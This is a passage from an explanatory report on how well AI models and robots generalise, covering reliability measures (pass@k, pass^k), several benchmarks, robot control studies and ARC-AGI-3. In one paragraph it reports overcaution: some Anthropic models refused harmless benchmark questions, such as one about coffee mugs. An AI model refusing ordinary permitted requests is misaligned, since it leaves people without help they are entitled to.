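The 73% is also an average of three very different results. When the two groups differed by date, the mismatched model lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied the rest. Two equally good models with about that many ties would each lose around 42%, so the disadvantage was small, though it tended to grow as the training data got older. The mismatched model lost 87% and won 2% when the groups differed by type of user, and lost 88% and won 1% when they differed by region.

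The loss rate was twice as high for types of user as for dates, which is puzzling because prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different dates. On MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are, the score was 0.61 for types of user, 0.54 for dates and 0.96 for random samples of the data.

The design probably explains part of this. In the comparisons by date, the oracle trained on all the data up to the test period and the other model trained on the earlier part of it, so much of their training data overlapped. There was no such overlap in the comparisons by user type. Heavy users also tended to reuse templates, changing little between prompts. No prompt appeared in both the training and test sets, but an oracle trained on the same users could still have seen near-copies of the test prompts.

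The study shows that a small model benefits greatly from training on prompts like those it will receive. This matters to a company that trains a customer-service model on last year's requests and then gains a new kind of customer. The result is much weaker evidence about frontier models, whose developers train them on a far wider range of requests.

### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

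GPT-4's results on the Alice puzzle raise the question of whether a model that is right half the time solves half of the problems reliably or all of them unreliably. A single score is not enough to tell which. That requires several attempts at each problem and two measures that summarise those attempts in opposite ways.

Let p be the model's success rate on one task, meaning the chance that a single attempt at it succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. Averaging each over the tasks in a benchmark gives:

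pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average of p^k

Pass@k and pass^k both equal the single-attempt score when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless every task has a success rate of exactly 0 or 1.

Suppose a model has a 96% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Its pass^4, the chance that four attempts all succeed, is 0.96^4, or 85%, and its pass@4, the chance that at least one succeeds, is almost exactly 100%. A second model always solves 96% of the tasks and never solves the other 4%, so its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 96%. The two models have the same single-attempt score, but trying again or taking a majority vote would fix nearly all of the first model's errors and none of the second's.

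For a given single-attempt score s, pass^k is lowest, at s^k, when errors are spread evenly over all tasks, and highest, at s, when the model either always solves or always fails each task. The closer a real model's pass^k is to s, the more consistent its errors are.

If a programmer can run tests on four attempts and keep one that works, pass@4 is the relevant measure. Pass^k is more relevant when a program sends each request once and acts on the answer without checking it, because errors then accumulate over many requests.

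### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark published by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues in late November 2026, applies both measures to easy questions. The paper tests 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into families of four similar prompts. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

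The team identified 23 basic skills from social-media posts about new models' elementary mistakes, public lists of failures and school-level reasoning tests. They then wrote new "seed" prompts for each skill. Each seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge and embarrassing for a strong model to get wrong. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had to answer it incorrectly at least once in four attempts.

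For each seed, the team wrote four variants that changed names, layout or the order of clauses but kept the logic and, as far as possible, the difficulty. The correct answer could differ from the seed's. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail, this time from a panel of seven. This produced 315 complete families.

Four people then attempted every seed with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the team kept the 251 families whose seed at least three of them solved. An audit for ambiguous prompts, wrong answers and unfaithful variants cut these to 136. Finally, the team dropped one variant per family, either one that the audit had flagged or the one that was easiest for models. This left 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image. The team published 112 prompts and kept the other 432 private.

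Every model attempted every prompt six times, with no tools. With c correct answers out of six, the estimate of pass^4 for a prompt is the share of all possible sets of four attempts in which every attempt was correct:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. Six correct answers out of six give 1, but five give only 5/15, or one third, and four give 1/15.

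*Family pass^4* estimates the chance that a model succeeds on all 16 attempts at a family, four on each of its four prompts. It is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 values, averaged over the 136 families. A model scores one third for a family if it answers three of the prompts correctly on every attempt and fails one of six attempts on the fourth. *Family pass@4* estimates the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds.

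The table gives the results for five of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort that Kelly and colleagues tested.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
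| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models solved 96% to 98% of the prompts on a single attempt (pass@1) and had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Small differences in pass@1 became large differences in family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. This is mostly arithmetic, because a set fails if any one of its 16 attempts fails.

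GPT-6.2 Astra got around 11 of the 544 prompts wrong nearly every time and was very reliable on the rest, so its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are almost identical, as with the second of the two invented models above. Because its errors were concentrated in this way, its family pass^4 was 92.4%. If they had been spread evenly, it would have been 0.978^16, or about 70%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent, with 31 points between its pass@4 and its pass^4.

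Kelly and colleagues cite the near-perfect family pass@4 as evidence that frontier models rarely fail these tasks for lack of underlying ability. That measure can't support the conclusion, because a model that always solved one prompt in each family and always failed the other three would also score 100%. The ordinary pass@4 is a better guide, and by that measure the top five models almost never solved 2% to 3% of the prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six attempts.

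#### Where the errors were

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most commonly misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many wrong answers were close, such as a count off by one. These shares are approximate because a language model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes, but a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

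In another 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key detail the team had changed. Many people mean this kind of error when they say that models memorise rather than reason, but it was a small part of the total.

Extra reasoning helped with text and symbols far more than with images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family pass^4 on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On vision tasks, it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

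The families also show that current models sometimes fail a variant of a problem they otherwise solve reliably. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three in all six attempts. Failing one prompt was also a weak predictor of failing the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected if failures on the four prompts were unrelated.

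#### How far to trust the result

The most obvious objection is that the choice of prompts inflates the failure rates. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded any question that every panel model answered correctly every time, so the failure rates are far higher than they would be for everyday questions of the same apparent difficulty. However, 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the selection was not aimed at them. A test built from the blind spots of older models may well underestimate how many *different* blind spots the newer ones have.

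Some variants may also be ambiguous or harder than the other prompts in their family. On average, seeds and variants were about equally difficult for the 12 best models, with pass^4 scores at most 4.5 points apart. But within a family, different models tended to fail the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of the failed attempts, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts had 11 failures in total.

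That variant passed the audit, but it may still contain a visual detail that confuses models but not people. The study did not test this, because the human volunteers attempted only the seeds. The audit also removed 115 of the 251 families that reached it, which suggests that clear, closely matched variants are difficult to write and that a few flawed ones may remain. Family pass^4 therefore partly measures a model's performance on the hardest of the four prompts, as well as its consistency across equivalent ones.

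People make mistakes on these questions too. On the 136 seeds that survived the filters, the volunteers were right 90.8% of the time, and the reviewer attributed all their misses to human error. The 12 best models all scored above 91% on the full set of prompts. There were only 86 seeds (63%) that all four volunteers answered correctly. This suggests that a perfect score is a demanding standard for people as well, although it isn't a human pass^4, because four people made one attempt each rather than one person making four.

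People and models tended to make mistakes on different types of task, and their accuracy across types was negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and did well on counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. This makes the models' errors harder for a user to anticipate. It also means that human mistakes don't explain away the models' results. When Kelly and colleagues kept only the 86 families whose seed all four volunteers had solved, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 hardly changed.

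Refusals also count as failures, which mattered only for Anthropic's models. Without refusals, Claude Opus 5.5's family pass^4 would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Counting them makes sense when measuring how useful a model is, because refusing a question about coffee mugs doesn't help the person who asked it, but a refusal isn't evidence that the model cannot count.

### Which failures have shrunk?

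Because this benchmark uses prompts chosen to make the panel models fail, a fairer comparison of old and new models uses only models that were not on the panel. Among these, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a family pass^4 of 54.2%, and its successor GPT-6.2 Sol had 86.9%. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

Google's small Flash models improved in all four skill areas between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Family pass^4 rose from 17.5% to 69.6% on reasoning and language, from 25.2% to 46.4% on spatial tasks, from 12.4% to 42.0% on vision, and from 66.9% to 76.8% on mathematical and symbolic tasks. Vision is still Gemini 3.8 Flash's weakest area. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model on the benchmark, reached 90.2% on vision, about the same as on spatial tasks.

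The Alice puzzle, a short text problem, became famous because a strong model's accuracy on it swung between nearly 0% and nearly 100% as the numbers changed. Failures of this kind appear to have declined the most, though the evidence is indirect because the newer benchmark contains different questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 of 98.3% on mathematical and symbolic prompts leaves little room for such swings, but the same model scored only 57.2% on those prompts at low reasoning effort.

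## Do generalist robots and agents cope with unfamiliar tasks?

A generalist agent is one model that acts in many tasks or environments, such as games, robot control and software. It acts many times in a row, and each action affects what it sees next, so a small error can lead it into a situation that its training never covered.

### Gato and its 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato learned mostly by imitation, using recordings of specialist programs that were already good at each game or control task. The team turned the recordings, including images and button presses, into one long sequence of small units called tokens. Gato learned to predict the next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next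 word.

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 control tasks, or about three quarters, on a scale where random play is 0% and the specialist's performance is 100%. This is an in-distribution result, because Gato had trained on all of these tasks. Training on such a broad mix also seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. It matched or beat the average human in 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44.

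The team kept four tasks out of training to test how Gato would handle new ones: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, an assembly task for a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in a 3D world, and the Atari game Boxing. Ideally, Gato would have learned each task from a demonstration in its prompt, but it could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a useful demonstration. The team instead fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato, training it further on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch.

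Earlier training helped on three of the four tasks. On the pole and assembly tasks, the version trained on all the data did best. On the apple task, training on other tasks from the same family of 3D worlds was enough to bring the network close to the maximum reward. On Boxing, no kind of earlier training helped, and the network trained from scratch seemed to do best, even though Gato's data included dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data.

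These four tests measure how well Gato learns a new task with practice, while block stacking comes closer to measuring whether it can do one without practice. Without fine-tuning, Gato used a real robot arm to stack one set of unfamiliar shapes in 24.5% of attempts and another in 66.5%, about as often as a model trained only for stacking. The goal was always to put the red block on the blue one. Before changing the goal to blue on green, the team collected 500 new demonstrations. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a model trained from scratch on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

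### New games

SIMA 2, a game-playing agent that Google DeepMind described in December 2025, is built on Gemini, which already has broad knowledge from text and images. It sees the game's screen and controls the keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The SIMA Team (2025) trained it mainly on recordings of people playing in seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and in three research environments. The agent then practised by trial and error in the same environments.

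In these environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to human performance. It was weaker at gathering resources and at combat than at handling objects. Each test started from a saved position that was not in the training data, but the menus, maps and items were familiar.

The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games kept out of its gameplay training: ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, and Minecraft, where they used 50 tasks. They describe the agent's generalisation to unseen environments as robust, but the doubled success rate and near-human performance apply only to the training environments. The human comparison also differs, because the people who played the training games were experienced, while those who played ASKA and Minecraft were new to the game and had only written instructions on its controls and rules.

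Neither of the two games was entirely unfamiliar. ASKA has its own graphics, menus and rules, but players gather resources, craft tools, build and fight, as they do in several of the training games. There is a huge amount of material about Minecraft online, and the team included the game partly to see how far Gemini's existing knowledge would help. The team also tried SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates on request. These worlds were new, but the team assessed the agent's behaviour there only qualitatively. Games designed to be new to every player, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, are a stricter test.

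### Phone and computer screens

Other agents operate ordinary software. They receive a screenshot and a goal, and respond with an action such as tapping a point on the screen or typing a word. In *Agent-ScanKit*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 18 openly available agents of this kind, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on phone, web and desktop tasks.

On AndroidControl, a set of phone tasks, the best agents completed 55% of tasks when given an instruction for every step and 24% when given only the goal. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of longer phone tasks, no agent completed more than 6% either way. Cheng and colleagues see the drop on GUI-Odyssey as a failure to generalise, since the agents had probably trained on material similar to AndroidControl.

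But some of the drop in task success from AndroidControl to GUI-Odyssey comes from the length of the tasks, which average about 6 screens in AndroidControl and 15 in GUI-Odyssey. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and every step has to be right, it will complete 53% of six-step tasks (0.9^6) but only 21% of fifteen-step tasks (0.9^15). With step-by-step instructions, the agent GUI-Owl-7B was about equally accurate per step on the two benchmarks (69.0% and 70.7%), yet its task success fell from 17% to 6%. Unfamiliar material is a more likely cause of failure for UI-TARS-7B-SFT, because its accuracy per step fell from 89.6% to 65.3%. Its task success fell from 55% to 1%.

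The team also tested what the agents rely on by editing the correct button out of screenshots from steps an agent had got right, filling the gap with the surrounding colours. OS-Genesis-8B still tapped within 50 pixels of its original choice 98.7% of the time. Most agents trained with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, did this less often, between 54% and 65% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the agents have memorised where buttons usually are. In the first test, the agents may instead have been making a reasonable guess by tapping where the button ought to be, since the instruction mentioned it and the rest of the screen looked normal. That doesn't explain the results of a second test, in which the team cropped the screenshot to the quarter that contained the button and enlarged that quarter. This made the button easier to see but changed its position, and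 all 11 agents tested became less accurate, by between 36 and 99 percentage points. These were all small open models from 2025 or earlier, and the frontier models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Many recent robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "put the lemon in the bowl", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, add a part that generates movements, and train the combined model on recordings of robots performing tasks, often with a person at the controls. The model can learn what a lemon looks like from the web data and how to pick one up from the recordings.

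A common test for such models is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects. π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, succeeds in 96.9% of its test runs. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for changes in the objects' starting positions that are too small to notice. A high score therefore shows little more than an ability to repeat the training tasks.

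Zhou and colleagues made larger changes, one kind at a time. They altered the objects' colour, texture or size, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, changed the task itself or replaced the background. They tested π0.5, its predecessor π0 and an older model, OpenVLA, all of which had scored above 90% on the original LIBERO benchmark. When the objects moved or the task changed, success rates fell sharply. The paper's abstract reports a drop to 0.0%, which is the worst case. With the objects moved, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, where the other two models never succeeded.

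When researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, a robot told to put the dressing in a basket picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and left its spot empty, the robot grasped at the air. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". A robot could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on when given each task separately, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two.

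These examples also show why a good score on a robustness test can be misleading. A robot that ignores its instructions will do equally well however someone words them. Zhou and colleagues make this point about the models' apparent stability when instructions or objects changed, which they attribute largely to overfitting. (Elsewhere, the same paper describes the models as very sensitive to rewording, so the evidence on wording is less clear than the evidence on position.)

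### More varied training data

The LIBERO models had been fine-tuned on a narrow set of scenes, so their collapse may have more to do with those scenes than with this type of model. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robots, on 120 new tasks in simulation. The robot arm and camera angles closely matched those in the recordings, but the scenes were new and the images came from a simulator.

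π0.5 did best, with 28.0% success, and the other four models scored between 3.4% and 15.5%. The average again covers a wide range. π0.5 succeeded in 65.7% of runs on tasks that involved counting, but in only 10.0% on tasks that depended on knowing how an object is used.

Yang and colleagues varied three things separately:

- **Instruction wording.** With a vaguer instruction for the same scene and goal, π0.5's success fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. Some of this drop may be fair, since a vague instruction gives less information about the goal.
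- **Scene complexity.** Most models did worse as the number of objects on the table rose, although π0.5 could still complete some tasks in heavy clutter.
- **Task length.** Success generally fell as tasks required more steps. On the tasks rated complex, π0.5 succeeded in only 13.5% of runs but earned 44% of the available partial credit, so it often got part of the way.

Other changes mattered much less. On two simple tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in at least 90% of runs under every change of lighting, at least 85% when the background or table texture changed, and 95% when the objects' starting positions varied by up to 20 cm. The success rate fell to 62.5% at 30 cm, and to 60% when the robot's wrist camera was moved. The tasks are too different from LIBERO-PRO's for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a model trained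 on varied scenes can learn to find an object instead of repeating a movement.

The simulated images may account for some of the failures. However, the four models also tested on real robots, in a project called RoboArena, ranked in the same order there. This supports using the simulation to rank models, but four is a small number, and the success rates could still differ.

### Training on corrected failures

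Robot training data usually contain only successful runs. They therefore include few examples of recovering from mistakes, so if the robot's gripper slips, the next camera image may already be out-of-distribution. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by using the robot's own failures.

They first trained π0.5 on successful runs in a simulator and let it attempt tasks. When it failed, planning software computed a correction, and the team added the corrected runs to the training data. The full method also trains a second movement generator on the uncorrected failures. While the robot is running, the system compares the two generators' outputs and steers the robot away from the movements produced by the second. The steering is strongest when the outputs differ, because successful and failed attempts often begin in the same way.

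The table gives the success rates on three tasks with unfamiliar objects or scenes, each over 75 runs.

| Training of π0.5 | Lift a cylinder (unseen shape and colour) | Stack cubes (cluttered scene) | Sort fruit (unseen objects and clutter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 14.7% | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| Plus corrected failures | 53.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Full method | 62.7% | 48.0% | 64.0% |

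In a similar but in-distribution scene without the clutter, the model trained only on successes stacked the red cube on the green one in 71.3% of runs, compared with 16.0% in the cluttered scene. Training on corrected failures as well raised the success rate by 5 points in the familiar scene and 25 in the cluttered one. On LIBERO, where π0.5 already scored 96.9%, the full method raised the average by only 1.5 points, so a developer looking only at that benchmark would have missed most of the benefit.

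The experiment doesn't establish that corrected runs are more useful for training than successful ones. Adding the corrected runs also made the training set larger, and the same number of extra successful runs might have helped too. Even with the full method, the robot failed in more than a third of runs on each unfamiliar task.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to pick up a yellow cube from five starting positions. Without the failure-based steering, it succeeded in 50% of 50 attempts, but its success rate was 0% at one position and 90% at another. With the steering, the average rose to 92% and the lowest rate for any position was 80%.

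### Frontier models as robot controllers

By late 2026, general-purpose models could control robots directly, without fine-tuning for the task. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with a fine-tuned π0.5 on ten tasks in simulated kitchens. In each task, the robot has to find something out before it can succeed. It may have to search drawers for an object, turn cubes over to see marks on hidden faces, or work out the order in which to slide the bolts that lock a puzzle box. It then presses a button to submit its work, and fails if even one object is misplaced.

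For each task, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of π0.5 on 500 demonstrations. Each copy had therefore been trained on its task, but the test kitchens had unfamiliar styles, and some of the puzzles had new configurations. The six general-purpose models received no demonstrations. On each of up to 200 turns, the harness (the software connecting the model to the robot) sent the model three camera images and the robot's position, and the model replied with one command, such as where to move the gripper.

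| Model | Puzzle Box | Average of the other nine tasks | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90% | 16.4% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 15.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 7.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 5.6% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 4.9% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 2% | 0% | 0.2% |

Each model had 50 attempts at each task. π0.5 solved the Puzzle Box once and never completed any of the other tasks.

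#### Why the general-purpose models did better

One likely reason is that π0.5 chooses its movements from what it currently sees, so it has no record of which drawers it has opened or which bolts wouldn't move. The general-purpose models kept the text of the whole episode, including their own earlier reasoning, although they could see only the two most recent sets of images.

The agents also had far more time to choose each command, because the simulated kitchen stood still while they did so. Gemini 4 Argon took an average of 81 minutes to control 4.3 minutes of robot activity and cost about $11 per attempt. π0.5 planned one second of movement at a time and sent 20 commands per second. A robot working around people in a real kitchen could not wait for the slower controller.

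Liu and colleagues also attribute π0.5's failure to the unfamiliar kitchens. When they gave it images from its Puzzle Box training runs, it predicted the recorded movements very accurately, so it had learned from the demonstrations. But in that check, the next image always came from a successful recording, whatever the model predicted. The check therefore can't show whether π0.5 would have solved the puzzle in a familiar kitchen. It might have failed there too, because it has no memory and its errors would have built up.

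#### Where the general-purpose models failed

Even the best two models failed more than three quarters of the time. To find out whether poor control of the robot explained these failures, the team tested three of the models on individual skills and gave them all the information they needed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80% of these tests, Claude Opus 5.5 in 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 72%. All three turned a cube over every time, but they opened a drawer or cabinet in only 30% to 60% of attempts.

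The team then traced the failures in the full tasks to their causes. For these three models, 38% to 41% of failures came from missing information, usually because the robot never opened the place where an object was hidden. Another 25% to 34% came from wrong decisions, such as misreading a label or leaving a visible object where it was. Physical errors, such as dropping an object, accounted for 19% to 23%. The remaining failures were side effects, such as tipping a mug to read its label and spilling the balls inside.

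These categories probably understate the importance of physical skill. If a model uses up its turns on one drawer and never opens the next, the unopened drawer counts as missing information. About a fifth of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures occurred in attempts that ran out of turns, but only 1% of Claude Opus 5.5's did.

The Puzzle Box offers a cleaner comparison, because some versions have a cover that hides how the bolts block one another. The robot then has to try a bolt, see what moves and learn from the result. On puzzles of matching length, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both succeeded in 94.4% of attempts without the cover. With the cover, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 96.4% of attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in only 36.8%, and in 12 of its 26 failed attempts it pulled the same blocked bolt at least three times.

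#### Other results from late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a more encouraging proof of concept, in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. But production lines are designed to be repetitive, so the result is stronger evidence that the robot can do a defined job reliably than that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

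In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Controlling a humanoid is very different from a language model's usual work, although outsiders can't check how much robot data Astra was trained on. Its score is much higher than any in RoboQuest, but the tasks are different, so the score doesn't show that the newer model is better at searching a kitchen or learning how an unfamiliar lock works.

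## How do models perform on tasks built to be new to them?

The internet has a lot of material about kitchens and Minecraft, so an agent that performs well in them may be relying on what it learned from that material. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to remove that advantage. Their designers invent every task from scratch, leave out anything that general knowledge would help with, and keep the tasks used for official scores secret.

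### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The series began in 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. His reason was that developers can make a program very good at one task, such as the board game Go, by training it on that task for long enough. If one person masters a card game after ten rounds and another after a thousand, both will do equally well on a test afterwards, but the first is the better learner. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmarks. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn anything that people can learn, just as efficiently.

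ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

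Conventional language models did badly on the first set, where GPT-4o scored 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The second set was harder for AI systems at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24% of the set's private puzzles.

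By then the foundation had begun to doubt that keeping puzzles secret was enough. It had given Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some puzzles as plain arrays of numbers, without naming the benchmark or saying which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches the benchmark's colour code. This could happen without anyone leaking the test. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. A secret puzzle may then closely resemble something in the training data. Similarly, training on half of the MuSR benchmark raised Olmo 3's accuracy on the other half. The foundation concluded that hidden tasks have to be out-of-distribution relative to the published examples.

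### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, press an undo button or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the goal or what the keys do. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures and avoid conventions such as green for "go".

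One of the public games has the code name ls20. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) and the blog post *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* describe an early version of it, which a player might work through like this:

1. Pressing an arrow key moves a piece across the map and uses up some energy. The player can infer that the piece is theirs and that moves are limited.
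2. Moving the piece onto a certain object changes the shape of a key.
3. When the key has the right shape, the exit door becomes active, and reaching it completes the level. If the energy runs out first, the level starts again.
4. The second level adds pellets that restore energy, and the third gives the key a colour that also has to match. Rotation matters too. By the eighth level, the player can see only part of the map.

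The first level of each game is a tutorial. In ls20, a player pressing keys at random would win the first level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine everything the player has learned.

A careful agent starts with small experiments. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives an example from a game much like ls20. Helper software had estimated an 80% probability that a certain square was the player. The agent tested this with a single action, pressing "up". As expected, the square moved one tile and a gauge shrank.

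Those costs matter because the score depends on the number of actions. Thinking is free. For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the model took. The level's score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, with unfinished levels counting as zero. A cap prevents very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. In a game with six levels, a model that matched the human baseline on the first three and completed no others would score (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 28.6%. If it took twice as many actions on each of those three levels, it would score 7.1%.

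The foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The foundation kept only games that at least two of the ten could finish, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which requires sending them to the developers' servers. The last 55 are for the annual competition, and very few people have access to them. According to the foundation, the hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

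### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, no frontier model reached 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that these two later models did no better. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of the two models' attempts and traced the low scores to recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

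The table gives official scores since then. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other column gives scores with what ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, a harness that uses the developer's own features for managing a model's memory.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
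| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal (2026), a news report in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, a figure that an October 2026 EconoTimes report attributes to the Provider Adapter run.

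### The two settings

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% odd because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to the model repeatedly losing its memory.

The first setting is *retained reasoning*, which keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The official harness discarded that reasoning, including the model's plans and insights, after every action. It kept only a record of past moves with brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn.

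The second is *compaction*, which summarises the conversation when it grows too long and lets the model continue from the summary. The official harness instead deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 screens fit within that limit. The human baseline for one level of the public game vc33 is around 50 actions, so the harness could delete the start of a level before the model reached its end.

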